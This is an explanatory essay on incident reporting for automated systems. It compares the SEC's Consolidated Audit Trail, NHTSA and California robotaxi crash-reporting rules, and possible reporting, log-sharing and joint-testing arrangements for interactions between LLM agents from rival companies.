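In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for shares or options from the broker that receives it through every change, transfer and trade. Brokers began reporting to it in June 2020, ten years after the flash crash. It still doesn't include futures, so if a crash began in E-mini futures again, the SEC and the CFTC would have to combine two sets of records.

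Matching records depends on accurate clocks. Suppose program A sells at noon and program B responds by selling five milliseconds later. If B's clock is 50 milliseconds slow, its log shows a sale 45 milliseconds before noon, and B appears to have started the price fall. The audit trail allows brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, so its records can't always show which of the fastest firms traded first. LLM agents exchange messages more slowly, which makes the messages much easier to put in order, provided each company keeps its log.

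The trading records also don't show why a program did what it did. Investigators of the 2010 crash could see that buyers had withdrawn, but they had to ask the firms whether a risk limit, a data check or a person had caused it.

### What federal crash reports contain

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, collects crash reports from the makers and operators of automated vehicles. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), give a company five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a tow truck removed a vehicle, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. The rules apply if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

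A crash requires physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The definition also covers a car that touches nothing itself but contributes to another vehicle's impact, for example by braking or steering. If a Waymo forces a Tesla to swerve into a parked van, the Waymo's part in the crash counts too. But if the Tesla swerves and hits nothing, as in the February incident in Austin, there is no crash to report. A standoff isn't reportable either.

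In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA refused to add near misses to its reporting requirements because they would increase the burden. It already expects about 5,425 reportable crashes involving automated driving a year. Recording every hard brake would certainly create a lot of paperwork, but a standoff that blocks a street for five minutes is much rarer, and the companies' own systems could probably detect it.

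#### Finding the second automated vehicle

Researchers can't count crashes between rival robotaxis simply by filtering the data. Each report has a "Crash With" field, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to an earlier version of the form, lists vehicle types such as passenger car, van or bus as its values, with none for another automated vehicle. That version also had a field for other companies expected to report the same incident. NHTSA has since shortened the form, and California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which has many of the same columns, has no such field.

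NHTSA links separate reports of one crash with a "Same Incident ID", according to its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It also encourages a company that knows of another report on the crash to give that report's number in its written narrative. These links work best if both companies file a report, which the rules often don't require.

Suppose a Tesla reverses into a stopped Waymo and causes $600 of damage. Tesla must report the crash because its car struck another vehicle, but Waymo need not, because its car was struck. In more serious crashes, NHTSA generally expects only one of the companies to report unless they have different information. Rivals keep separate logs, so they nearly always have different information, and a strict reading would mean two reports. But the companies decide for themselves whether their information differs.

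*Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that NHTSA cut duplicate reports because they had "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion. This reasoning is sensible for the pairs it gives as examples, such as a car's operator and the developer of the same car's software, who would mostly be describing the same data. But when the companies own different cars, the second report could show why the other car moved.

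The narrative is often the only place a reader can learn what the two cars did, and companies may ask to keep parts of it confidential. Consumer Reports objects to this in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, arguing that researchers and the public need the narratives to understand how crashes happen. NHTSA reviews these requests and withholds the text until it decides.

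#### The missing miles

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. While preparing its comparison with human drivers, IIHS counted 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles that people would probably have reported to the police, 50 involving vehicles from Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, and 10 involving Zoox. Without the other companies' mileage, those counts don't show which was safest. Ten crashes would be a good record over 10 million miles but a poor one over 500,000. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about the missing mileage data.

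NHTSA replies that it designed the reports to give early warning of defects, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding a faulty brake. But the risk of an interaction failure depends on how often different companies' cars meet, and estimating that would require knowing when and where each fleet was driving, not just its total mileage.

California has gone further. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, announces rules that require companies to report data on miles travelled, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The reporting duties depend on a company's permit, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. A standoff in San Francisco like the one in Austin could therefore leave an official record, though perhaps as two separate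 immobilisations that nobody connects.

The state's approach may not spread. NHTSA wants national rules to replace what it calls a "patchwork" of state laws, and it plans to make its crash-reporting order a permanent regulation. City staff rarely have access to robotaxi data, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials. The guide points cities to the Mobility Data Specification, a shared data format that cities developed with private transport companies. If every robotaxi company used it to report stalled cars, a city could tell when two cars had stalled at the same time and place.

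### Reports of incidents between agents

No comparable reporting system exists for LLM agents. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. These laws focus mainly on severe harm, such as deaths or a loss of control over a model. An error such as two agents repeatedly booking the same hotel room would fall far below the threshold, even if it affected thousands of customers.

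Public collections cover smaller incidents. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers maintain, relies largely on news reports, so it has the same weakness as the robotaxi videos. Journalists are more likely to report an odd dispute between two chatbots than a thousand slightly overpriced purchases. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common format for AI incident reports, which would make collections easier to combine.

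For agents, an incident report also needs detail that a news story can't supply. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need an agent's activity logs and information about its set-up and tools. When two companies are involved, investigators need this from both. A shared task number and the time of each message would be enough to match the two sets of records and put the conversation in order. Each agent's instructions and model version might then explain why the conversation went as it did.

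Different storage periods could be an obstacle. If one company deletes its logs after 30 days and the other after a year, a customer who discovers a mistaken order after six weeks can get only one company's record of the exchange. A common minimum storage period would solve this, but the logs may contain private messages and payment details, so the companies would also need rules on who can read them.

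### Rivals' objections

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before sharing tests or records, most obviously to protect trade secrets. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that trading firms keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020. Joint tests can avoid this conflict because each company can run its agent on its own computers and exchange only messages, as software makers do at a Connectathon.

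An agent's messages can still reveal its strategy. A competitor that negotiates with a shopping agent 10,000 times could work out the highest price the agent tends to accept. A neutral host could prevent this by choosing the scenarios itself, limiting the number of trials, and telling each company only about failures that involved its own agent.

Joint testing of pricing software poses a problem under competition law, because it could teach the programs to keep prices high. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs lost most of the extra profit they made from high prices when they were paired with programs they had not trained with. A joint test could supply that missing training. To prevent this, the host would have to switch learning off during the test or delete what the programs had learned afterwards.

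Most other joint testing is less risky, since companies can discuss deadlocks and faulty messages without mentioning prices. In America, companies that notify the authorities of a joint research venture also face only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if a court later finds that the venture broke competition law. AI developers already share some safety information. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to exchange details of vulnerabilities and threats.

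Liability may be harder to deal with. If a company learns of a failure in a joint test and releases its agent anyway, a future claimant can use the test result as evidence against it. The two universities whose driverless cars collided at Victorville could publish a frank joint account partly because nobody was hurt and neither university sold cars.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection excludes crimes and accidents. Separately, claimants suing for damages can't use the official accident investigators' final report as evidence.

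NHTSA instead compels companies to report, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. That suits crashes, which leave damage and witnesses, so a company that hides one risks being caught. A standoff or failed negotiation between agents leaves much less evidence, so a regulator would seldom find out that a company had failed to report one. A confidential channel like NASA's would probably collect more of these cases, although companies might still withhold the most embarrassing ones.
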